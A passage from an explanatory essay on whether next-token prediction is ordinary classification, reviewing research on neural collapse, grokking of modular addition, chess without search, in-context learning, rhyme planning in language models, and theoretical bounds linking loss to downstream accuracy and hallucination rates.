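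These findings are compatible with the image experiments. Kunstner and colleagues did not claim that uneven classes were the only cause, and a training set used as one batch is the largest possible batch. For a fixed number of examples, larger batches also mean fewer steps. In the simplified problem above, the rare class's parameter would still be at 90% of its starting value after 100 steps but close to zero after 10,000. The simplified problem ignores the noise in small batches, so it can be only part of the explanation.

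The theory is still developing. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) analyses a softmax model built to isolate the effect of uneven frequencies. It also cites newer work by Srećković and others that attributes much of the gap to SGD's inability to maintain large effective learning rates.

The altered image collections matter more to the claim about learning than the full explanation of Adam's advantage does. Once the digits' class frequencies resembled those of words, gradient descent had the same trouble with rare digits as with rare words. In this respect, predicting text is the same kind of classification problem as labeling images, but harder.

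### Neural collapse in image classifiers

Image classifiers often develop a very regular internal structure late in training. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020). They continued to train networks that already classified every training image correctly, and observed four changes in the feature vectors and the output layer:

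1. The feature vectors of all the images in a class move towards their average, the class mean.
2. The class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle, measured from their common centre. Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
3. The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the image's feature vector.

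This pattern is called *neural collapse*. If the collapse were complete, the feature vector of a training image would encode only the image's class. A black cat asleep on a sofa and a ginger cat climbing a tree would have the same vector.

Wu and Papyan list the usual conditions for neural collapse: the number of classes is at most one more than the number of features, the classes are equally common, similar inputs don't have conflicting labels, and training continues until the loss is close to zero. Language models normally meet none of these conditions. The small version of GPT-2, for example, has far more classes than features.

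Wu and Papyan tested whether language models collapse anyway by training 230 small ones, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories. The stories contain 29,233 distinct tokens, so each model was a classifier with 29,233 classes. For each token, they treated the feature vectors of all the contexts that came before it as the members of one class.

They found that the models moved partway towards collapse. By their measure, the vectors within a class clustered more tightly in larger models and after more training, and the models with tighter clusters predicted new stories better. The class means also spread out more evenly, although 29,233 of them cannot all be equally far apart in a space with at most 1,024 dimensions. Larger models more often chose the token whose class mean was nearest. But the output weights didn't line up any better with the class means as the models grew.

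On this evidence, a language model could be like an image classifier that hasn't finished training. Its feature vectors would still be moving toward the same tidy arrangement, and their remaining spread would be noise that more training might remove.

### Leftover noise or stored context

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, disputes that reading with measurements from 14 published models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao grouped the feature vectors by the token that came next, then grouped the tokens into ten broad categories. The total variance of the vectors splits exactly into three parts:

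| Source of the variance | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

GPT-2 XL is an exception because its category averages lie almost on a single line. In a fully collapsed classifier, the figure in the first row would be zero. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size in any of the three model families.

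Soft labels may explain the large share in the first row. "Doctor" can follow both "She is excellent at her role as a" and "The nurse ran to fetch the", but "lawyer" is a likely alternative in the first context, while "bandages" is likelier than "lawyer" in the second. If the network gave both contexts the same feature vector, the output layer would have to give them the same probabilities for every token. A model can therefore predict better if it gives them different vectors.

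Abrahao proved a related result for a choice between two tokens. It sets a minimum for the spread of the feature vectors, measured as their average squared distance from their mean:

spread ≥ 16 × q × (1 − q) × I / R²

Here q is the average probability of the first token when the choice is between these two, and I is how much the context reveals about which of them comes next. R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' output weights. If the context reveals nothing, I is zero and the vectors can collapse. If the tokens are equally common and the context nearly determines which comes next, I is close to 0.69 and the spread must be at least about 2.8/R².

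Across 286 pairs of tokens in four models, the part of the spread that separates the two tokens always exceeded this minimum and was typically 21 times as large. For categories with more than two tokens, the minimum is still a conjecture.

The result shows that some spread is necessary, but not that all of it stores useful context. Abrahao compared whole categories and found that token averages were more spread out where context mattered more to the choice of token. The much larger spread within single tokens showed no such relationship. Abrahao suggests that the spread within tokens also stores context for the rest of the model's predictions. The doctor example makes that plausible, but the comparison didn't test it.

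Measurements from different stages of training are better evidence against the idea that collapse is merely unfinished. In the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from throughout training, the share of variance within single tokens fell to about 67% in the first few hundred steps, then rose above 83% while the models' predictions kept improving. If this variance were noise that training removes, its share should have kept falling. These models never reached the near-zero loss at which image classifiers collapse, so the measurements don't rule out a later fall. But a language model can't reach such a low loss on new text because of the entropy floor.

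### A problem with the measure of collapse

Wu and Papyan found that the vectors within a class clustered more tightly as models grew, while Abrahao found no consistent trend. They studied different models and texts, and they also measured clustering in importantly different ways.

A common measure of collapse for two classes divides their average variance by the squared distance between their means. Wu and Papyan divide by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to classes that are hard to tell apart. Suppose two classes each have a variance of 4 and their means are 2 apart. The common measure gives 4/4, or 1, and Wu and Papyan's gives 4/16, or 0.25. If every feature vector doubles in length, the variance becomes 16 and the distance becomes 4. The common measure is still 1, but Wu and Papyan's falls to 16/256, or about 0.06, so the classes look four times more collapsed even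 though only the scale has changed.

Abrahao rejects this measure after finding that it distorted an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. That version reported a 145-fold improvement from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. The larger number of features alone accounted for a factor of 64, and with the common measure the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

Abrahao's criticism applies to Wu and Papyan's main trend, though Abrahao doesn't name them. They used the same formula and report that the class means in their models grew longer with more features and more training, so some or all of the apparent tightening could come from longer vectors. Recalculating it with the common measure would settle the question.

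Wu and Papyan also compared 21 models of the same size and design that differed only in the order of their training data, which removes the effect of model size. Tighter clusters still went with better predictions, but the relationship was weak. Cluster tightness accounted for 19% of the variation in loss and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0485), and it was one of seven properties tested. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule accounted for 49%, and that measure doesn't change when all the vectors grow by the same factor. So some features of neural collapse do go with better prediction, even if the trend with size is doubtful.

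### What soft labels change

Training can still group contexts together, but by their set of possible next tokens rather than a single one. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* predicts that contexts with the same set will develop feature vectors that point in nearly the same direction. A smaller component of the scores preserves the differences in how likely each token is. For example, "doctor", "lawyer" and "reviewer" might have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% in one context and 10%, 60% and 30% in another. The two vectors would point in almost the same direction, but the model would still give each context its own probabilities.

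The paper confirmed this in a four-layer transformer trained almost to the entropy floor on about 400 distinct contexts, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens. Unlike ordinary language models, the model had more features than tokens, so the result may not fully apply to them. But it suggests that language models and image classifiers both tend to bring inputs with similar labels together.

Images can also have soft labels. Thrampoulidis cites earlier work that averaged the labels several people gave to the same picture. If six people out of ten call a blurry photograph a cat and four call it a fox, the best prediction is 60% cat and 40% fox, and the entropy floor is 0.97 bits. A classifier trained on such labels has to learn proportions, as a language model does.

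The learning version of the continuity claim is therefore right that both kinds of network adjust to the labels in the same way, but wrong if it means that they end up with the same kind of internal representation. Uneven token frequencies mostly change how quickly a network learns and which optimizer works best. The variety of possible next tokens changes what the network has to learn, because a language model that kept only the most likely token for each context would predict badly. An image classifier with one label per photograph can discard almost everything that distinguishes one cat from another, but this doesn't imply that a language model will discard the differences between contexts.

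## Skills found in networks trained by classification

Labels affect which skills a network acquires as well as what it represents internally. Researchers have studied this by training networks on data that require a particular skill and checking whether the skill appears. They have also trained networks on labels that no skill could predict.

### Memorizing random labels

The animal classifier with random labels, described earlier, has a real counterpart. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained several standard networks on the correct labels, then trained the same networks on random ones without changing any settings. These are the results for two of the networks, without the usual measures against memorizing:

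| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (convolutional) | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three-layer network without convolutions | Correct | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer network without convolutions | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million images randomly labeled with 1,000 categories.

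Image classifiers can fit random labels, so they aren't limited to representing simple rules. Such a limit would have helped explain why they work on new photographs, because a simple rule that fitted the training set would probably hold for other photographs too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the central puzzle as why networks that can fit almost anything still generalize well when the labels are real.

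The network's design also affects how well it generalizes. Both networks in the table fit the correct labels perfectly, but the convolutional one is 33 percentage points more accurate on new photographs. Perfect training accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how general the learned rule is, even when the labels are correct.

When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the random share grew. A single network can evidently learn general features from the correct labels and memorize the random ones. Text similarly mixes grammar, which carries over to new sentences, with details such as phone numbers that have to be memorized.

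A network trained on images with random labels learns no general rule for the labels, but it can still learn some of the structure of the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that were trained first on random labels and then on new images. The earlier training helped in some settings and hurt in others, where the later layers had become too specialized.

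### An algorithm for modular addition

Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. *Modular addition* is the same operation with any number of positions. On a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than a full turn.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113 as a classifier with 113 classes. The input was two numbers and an equals sign, and the label was the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

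The network soon got every training pair right by memorizing them, but it did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues examined the parameters to find out what the network was computing. It had learned to add numbers by adding angles:

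1. The first layer turns each number into the cosine and sine of an angle. The angle is the number × k × 360° / 113, where k sets how many full turns the numbers 0 to 112 make.
2. The middle layers combine the values for the two input angles, A and B, into the cosine and sine of their sum:

   cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

3. The output layer scores each possible answer, whose angle is C:

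   score = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C = cos(A + B − C)

4. The network does this for several values of k and adds up the scores.

With k = 1, 50 becomes an angle of 159.3° and 80 becomes 254.9°. Their sum is 414.2°, the same direction as 54.2°, which is the angle for 17. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the answer returns to 0 after 112 without any extra step. The score is highest when C matches A + B, so 17 gets the highest score, 1.

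But 18 gets 0.998, almost as high. The network separates such neighbours by using five larger values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 17 would get a total of 5 and 18 would get about −2.

Step 3 is an ordinary classifier's output layer, with the cosine and sine of A + B as the features and the cosine and sine of C as the weights for class C. Nobody programmed this trigonometry into the network.

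The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five values of k raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else from the scores lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

Memorizing and adding angles can both bring the training loss close to zero. Nanda and colleagues attribute the network's change from memorizing to adding angles to *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, because adding angles works with smaller parameters. Without weight decay or a similar measure, the networks never generalized. The change was also more gradual than it appeared from the accuracy. The network built up the angle method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its loss on new pairs hardly changed.

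*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found traces of the method in networks that never generalized. These networks, which were not transformers, were trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that their test accuracy was 0.40%. Idealized networks built from the wave patterns in their weights reached 95.8%. A network can therefore contain a partly formed algorithm even when its test accuracy is very low.

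Networks can learn different methods for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that Zhong and others had found networks using a different algorithm, which they named "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method above. Even networks that use the clock method can learn different values of k. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition between frequencies within each neuron, decided by their initial strength and alignment.

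Researchers are still working out why training leads to waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because a network can represent the answer with them, and tries to derive the waves from the training data. Even for a task with only 12,769 possible inputs, explaining the finished network has been easier than predicting it.

### Chess from labelled positions

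Chess has far too many positions to memorize. Strong chess programs usually *search*, meaning they examine many sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without searching.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion labelled examples. The paper divided the chance of winning, from 0% to 100%, into 128 equal bins and used these as the classes. The largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, receives a position and a move and assigns a probability to each bin.

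To choose a move, the program runs the network on every legal move and calculates each move's average chance of winning. If the network gave a 70% probability to a bin near 60% and a 30% probability to a bin near 40%, the average would be about 54%. The program plays the move with the highest average.

The training differed slightly from ordinary classification. Ruoss and colleagues used soft labels that gave some weight to neighbouring bins, so that the loss was smaller for near misses than for distant ones. This made little difference in a comparison using a smaller network, which solved 82.0% of a set of chess puzzles when trained with soft labels and 80.6% with ordinary ones.

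The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorizing positions can't explain the result.

Against other programs, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. When the network's top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm this and pick one, because the network sometimes switched back and forth between different ways of winning.

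One objection is that the skill came from Stockfish. The labels contain the results of its searches, so the network was copying a program that already played very well. Ruoss and colleagues largely accept this as a limit of their method, writing that a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labelled its data. In games against other programs, Stockfish was rated 2713 with the same thinking time it had used for the labels, over 400 points above the network.

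The objection is right that the network's knowledge came from Stockfish, but Stockfish didn't label the new positions that arose in the network's games. The network had to estimate their value with a fixed amount of calculation, without trying out sequences of moves. Classification training had therefore produced a good approximation of a search, although this result isn't evidence that a network could learn to play better than its teacher.

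### Outplaying the players in the training data

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a network trained by ordinary next-token prediction could play better chess than the people whose games it learned from. Their transformers had 50 million parameters and learned from written records of Lichess games, one character at a time. The researchers didn't give them the rules or show them the board. Each network trained only on games between players below a certain rating.

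The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the most probable tokens when generating text. At a temperature of 1, it chooses tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, while near 0 it almost always chooses the most probable one.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and 10% make each of six different mistakes. A model that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and nearly 100% of the time close to 0. Because the players make different mistakes, the most common move can be better than the typical player's choice.

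Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that lowering the temperature is necessary for a model to outperform the best player in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have supplied each move. A model that exactly reproduces the proportions of moves in that setting performs like the average player, who can't be better than the best one. In the actual games, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a small number of positions.

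The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers found less variety in these players' moves and suggest that the players' mistakes were too similar to cancel out, since a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

This partly answers the objection about Stockfish. A network trained to imitate can outperform everyone it imitates, at least by removing their individual errors. But in these games the better moves were already common in the data, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say they found no evidence of new reasoning. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), calls this effect "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from two other ways of surpassing the sources, skill selection and skill generalization. In its experiments with simulated experts, diverse training data again helped.

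### Learning from examples in the context

A language model can often use an invented word correctly in a new sentence if the prompt defines the word and gives a few examples of its use. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model learns the task from its context, without any change to its parameters. The ability was a surprise because developers hadn't designed the training to produce it.

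In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used images instead of text to investigate where in-context learning comes from. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training example showed a transformer eight characters, each followed by its label, and then one more character to classify. The loss was cross-entropy on the last character's label.

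Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could learn the labels, as an ordinary classifier does. But in some sequences, which the researchers called "bursty", the final character had already appeared three times with its label, so the network could find the answer in the context instead. A second character also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label wasn't enough.

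The researchers tested for in-context learning with two characters that the network had never seen. They labelled the characters 0 and 1 at random, showed the network four examples of each, and asked it to label another drawing of one of them. The network could not answer from memory, and guessing would be right half the time.

In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences grew. When most sequences were bursty, it also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each character rarer. This makes sense because learning 1,600 labels separately takes a long time, while looking for a matching character in the context works for all of them. In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence.

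However, the networks that learned well from context were worse at remembering the labels from training. Language models can do both, possibly because word frequencies are uneven. Chan and colleagues found that when the characters' frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, one network could remember the labels of common characters and still learn new ones from context. The uneven frequencies that slow down learning for rare words may therefore also help a model develop the ability to learn from context.

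The result depended on the architecture as well as the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, failed to learn from context even with the same data and a similar number of parameters. Transformers also failed with the wrong data. The experiment shows that image classification can produce in-context learning if the examples come in sequences with some of the statistics of text. It was much smaller than the training of a language model, so it doesn't prove that in-context learning in chatbots has the same cause.

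### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A rhyming poem seems difficult for a model that writes one token at a time. If the model looks for a rhyme only at the end of a line, there may be no suitable word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, prepares for the rhyme earlier.

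Researchers trained a second network to imitate a language model's internal calculations using parts that are easier to interpret. For example, one part might be active for the word "rabbit" and another for words that rhyme with "it". The researchers then strengthened or suppressed the corresponding activity in the original model to see how its writing changed.

One prompt gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued with a rhyme, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The parts of the model that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" tended to make the model end the line with "habit" and change the earlier words to fit. This intervention worked only at the line break.

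The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems. The model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases, often in a sentence that suited it. For instance, after a first line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced a line about a meadow.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model hadn't planned in the others or their method had missed it. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. The rhyme result is therefore good evidence that planning can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does.

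Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, which leaves open whether next-token prediction alone would be enough. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They changed the models' internal activity at the end of a poem's first line to favour a different rhyme. In one case, the ending of a line changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

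Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the models complete the second line again. All the models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line led towards it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, but a shared topic could account for part of the effect. A first line about the night may lead to a second line about stars and lamps, which makes "light" a likely ending even without a plan.

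Other researchers have used stricter tests and found less planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a word as planned only if it appears in the output and influences the words before it. The largest of the five Qwen-3 models they examined in detail, with 14 billion parameters, passed this test over a short distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because it was going to write "accountant", while the smallest models always chose "a".

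In couplets, steering could move the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it didn't make that rhyme any more natural. These models seemed to represent the required sound without adapting the earlier words to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar gap between having information and using it. In the largest models of three families, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the internal activity at the line break. Replacing this activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line. The Llama model is more than twice the size of the Gemma model, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

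Next-token prediction can encourage planning because human writers plan. If a poet chose "rabbit" before writing the line, the words leading up to it contain hints of that choice, and a model that infers the choice can predict those words better. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to do this late because it is demanding and simpler methods reduce the loss first.

### Which skills a body of text produces

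The dismissive argument works only if its first premise, that classifiers just match patterns, implies a limit on what a language model can do. The networks for modular addition and chess are counterexamples to that premise, and they show that training by classification does not restrict a network to a low level of skill. If "pattern matching" also covers adding angles and judging chess positions, then calling a model a pattern matcher no longer implies that its abilities are limited.

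The lack of a low limit on what classifier training can teach a network isn't enough to support the optimistic argument. For modular addition and chess, researchers designed the data around a skill they had already chosen. Developers who collect web pages for pretraining don't know every skill that would help predict the text, or which of those skills the network will learn.

A model that is more capable in general is not always better at chess. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model trained on general text and then tuned to follow instructions. It was rated 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. They left out GPT-4, a newer and generally more capable model, because earlier tests had found that it struggled to finish a game without making illegal moves. Post-training may have contributed to the difference.

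A model may also need a skill to predict text that seems unrelated to that skill. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The part that handles the last digits was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. For example, the journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, so a model that can add the volume number to 1959 can predict the year.

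Learning addition can therefore help a model predict the years in a list of references. Whether the model learns it also depends on what else would reduce the loss, such as memorizing the years or finding a shortcut that works only on familiar examples. Hanna and Ameisen think models acquire planning piecemeal for this reason. A small model may learn to choose between "a" and "an", which matters in almost every document, without learning to prepare a rhyme, which matters in very few.

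## What a low prediction error does and does not guarantee

A perfect predictor of text would need even rarely useful skills, such as planning a rhyme, because perfect prediction requires modelling whatever produced the text. But a real model always has some avoidable error left, and what it can do depends on where in the text that error falls.

### Predicting the end of a detective novel

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated the argument with a detective novel. After hundreds of pages of characters and clues, the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict that name with confidence, a model has to work out who did it.

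Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, went further, arguing, as the AGI Friday post does, that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One example is the factoring problem that Cao and Vempala later analysed. Another is the results section of a scientific paper, because researchers can record a result they could not have foreseen, but the predictor has to foresee it. People also make mistakes without effort, but predicting a particular person's mistakes takes knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, so doing it well can require more than human ability.

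Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this proves. One objected that the lowest possible loss shows little about the loss a particular system can reach, which depends on its design and computing limits. Others answered that Yudkowsky had claimed only that loss keeps falling as prediction improves past the human level. These positions are compatible. Yudkowsky himself agreed that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. The argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show how far any actual model will get.

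In *Intuitions on language models*, a set of slides from OpenAI, Jason Wei made a more modest case by describing next-word prediction as millions of tasks learned at once. A model learns geography from completing "The capital of Azerbaijan is" and arithmetic from an answer key containing "3 + 8 + 4 =". In one of Wei's examples, Iroh goes into the kitchen to make tea, Zuko stands next to him, and the text continues "Zuko left the". To predict "kitchen" rather than "store", a model has to keep track of where Zuko is.

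### Rare skills in an average loss

Losses calculated with natural logarithms are in units called *nats*. Suppose a skill raises the probability of the correct token from 0.10 to 0.74, which lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats. If the skill matters for only one token in a thousand, the average loss falls by:

2 / 1,000 = 0.002 nats

By comparison, the average loss in Buchanan and colleagues' experiment fell by 0.16, or 80 times as much, when they went from 304 million parameters to 655 million.

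Predicting the murderer's name in a detective novel has little effect on a model's average loss. If five suspects are equally likely, solving the case lowers the loss on one token by log 5, or 1.61 nats. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that lowers the average by 0.000016 nats. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss even though only one can solve the case.

Wei makes the same point with invented weights, in which grammar counts for a thousandth of overall accuracy and spatial reasoning for a millionth. If overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, some skills may have improved a lot and others not at all. The slides also sort 202 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, by how performance changed as models grew:

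| Change with scale | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 29% |
| Stayed low, then rose sharply | 33% |
| Stayed flat | 22% |
| Showed no clear relationship | 13% |
| Got worse | 2.5% |

In one example, two smaller OpenAI models repeated an English sentence about soccer and tennis instead of translating it into Spanish. The next larger model translated it.

A skill that barely affects the average loss can still get plenty of training. If it affects one token in a thousand, a training set the size of Llama 3's has 15 billion such tokens, and each produces as large a correction to the scores as any other token with the same predicted probabilities. A model may therefore learn a rare skill well, but developers can't tell from the average loss whether it has, so they have to test for the skill directly.

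### A guarantee for tasks phrased as sentence completion

For some tasks, a low enough loss guarantees good performance. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proves this for text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable.

The method adds a phrase like "This movie is" to the end of the review and uses the model's probabilities for the next word. Words such as "good" get positive weights and words such as "boring" get negative ones. The program multiplies each word's probability by its weight, adds up the results, and classifies the review as favourable if the total is positive.

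The guarantee depends on four quantities:

- ε is the model's *excess loss*, its average loss minus the entropy floor.
- τ is the classification loss that the method would have if it used the true next-word probabilities. It is small only if the task really can be phrased as sentence completion.
- B is the size of the largest weight. It has to be large if telling words like "good" and "boring" are unlikely to come next.
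- γ measures how much of the language model's text resembles the task. If film reviews like those in the test make up a thousandth of the text, γ is 0.001.

The theorem is then:

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2 × B² × ε / γ)

One suitable classification loss is the hinge loss, which is never lower than the share of wrong answers. Suppose τ is 0.05, B is 2 and the excess loss ε is 0.001 nats. If the text consists entirely of film reviews, γ is 1 and the limit is 0.05 + 0.09, so the method gets at most about 14% of reviews wrong. If reviews make up only a thousandth of the text, the limit is 0.05 + 2.83, which guarantees nothing because no method can get more than 100% wrong. To restore the 14% limit, ε would have to fall to one millionth of a nat.

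The proof has three steps. First, a small excess loss on a context means the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, which limits the error in the weighted total. Second, dividing by γ allows for the possibility that the model's errors are concentrated on the task. As Saunshi and colleagues point out, a model could have 1,000 times the average excess loss on a thousandth of the text and none elsewhere. Third, an error in the total can raise the classification loss by at most the size of that error.

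Real errors are probably spread more evenly, and Saunshi and colleagues proved a stronger version that accounts for their actual distribution. They also tested whether sentence completion realistically describes such tasks. On sentences from film reviews, the small version of GPT-2 reached 82.6% accuracy using the probabilities of at most 30 chosen words, and 85.4% with an added prompt. Training a classifier on the model's full feature vectors gave 87.5% without the prompt, so the probabilities of a few words contained most of the useful information.

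Saunshi and colleagues explain well why next-token prediction helps with sentiment and topic classification. But nobody knows the exact entropy floor of ordinary text, so developers can't calculate ε for a real model or the guarantee that depends on it. Their theorem also doesn't cover writing a proof or a computer program, where no single next word determines whether the answer is right.

### Tasks that may not need pretraining

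Even if pretraining is guaranteed to lead to good results on a task, the task may not require it. In *For Perception Tasks*, Balestriero and Huang (2024) compared two ways of training language models for sentiment analysis, spam detection and toxicity detection. They trained one set of models from random parameters, using only the task data. They adapted another set of pretrained models with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

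The models that started from random parameters performed nearly as well as the pretrained ones, and sometimes better. Some had billions of parameters and learned from only a few thousand labelled examples, yet they were accurate on new text. Balestriero and Huang suggest that the network's design does more than researchers had assumed to favour rules that generalize.

One plausible reason is that spam and abuse often contain telltale words, which a network can learn from a few thousand messages. If so, the finding would not extend to questions about chemistry or law, because a network can't learn enough about either subject from a few thousand labels. The finding also concerns only models that have been trained on the specific task. A user can ask a current chatbot to classify a review without supplying any labels, as in Jurafsky and Martin's prompt about Jackie Chan, but a network with random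 parameters can't do that.

### A classifier's errors inside a language model

Low loss can also make certain errors unavoidable. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement from a language model, such as a made-up date of birth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often base models produce such errors. The proof turns the base model into a classifier that labels statements as valid or invalid.

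The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, and assumes that the training data contain only valid ones. The result uses three quantities:

- The *error rate* is the probability that a text generated by the base model is an error.
- The *misclassification rate* is the share of wrong answers on an "Is-It-Valid" test. Half the examples come from the same source as the training data and are valid. The other half are errors, all equally likely. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the base model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors.
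- The *calibration gap*, δ, compares the total probability of all the accepted texts under the model with their total probability in the source of the training data. If the model gives them 70% and the source gives them 72%, δ is 0.02.

The theorem is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts / number of errors) − δ

The classifier can go wrong by accepting errors or by rejecting valid texts. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors, each making up a thousandth of the invalid half of the test. The classifier accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above a thousandth. The share of errors it accepts is therefore no larger than the probability that the model generates one of the accepted errors.

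Now suppose the classifier rejects 20% of the valid half. If the calibration gap is zero, the model also gives the rejected texts a total probability of 20%. Each rejected text has a probability of at most a thousandth, so if there are only a few valid texts, they can't account for much of that 20%, and the rest must be on errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can affect only half of the test.

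### Birthdays the model has never seen

Birthdays show how this works. Ignoring leap years, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model has no information about Mia Holdner's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. The cutoff is 1/364, so the classifier rejects all the dates, including the right one. It gets the whole valid half of the test wrong and the whole invalid half right, a misclassification rate of 50%. The theorem gives:

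error rate ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 = 99.725%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%, so the lower limit is almost exact here. If the model always gives the right date for 80% of people and has no information about the other 20%, the misclassification rate is 10% and the lower limit is 19.7%, while the actual error rate is just under 20%.

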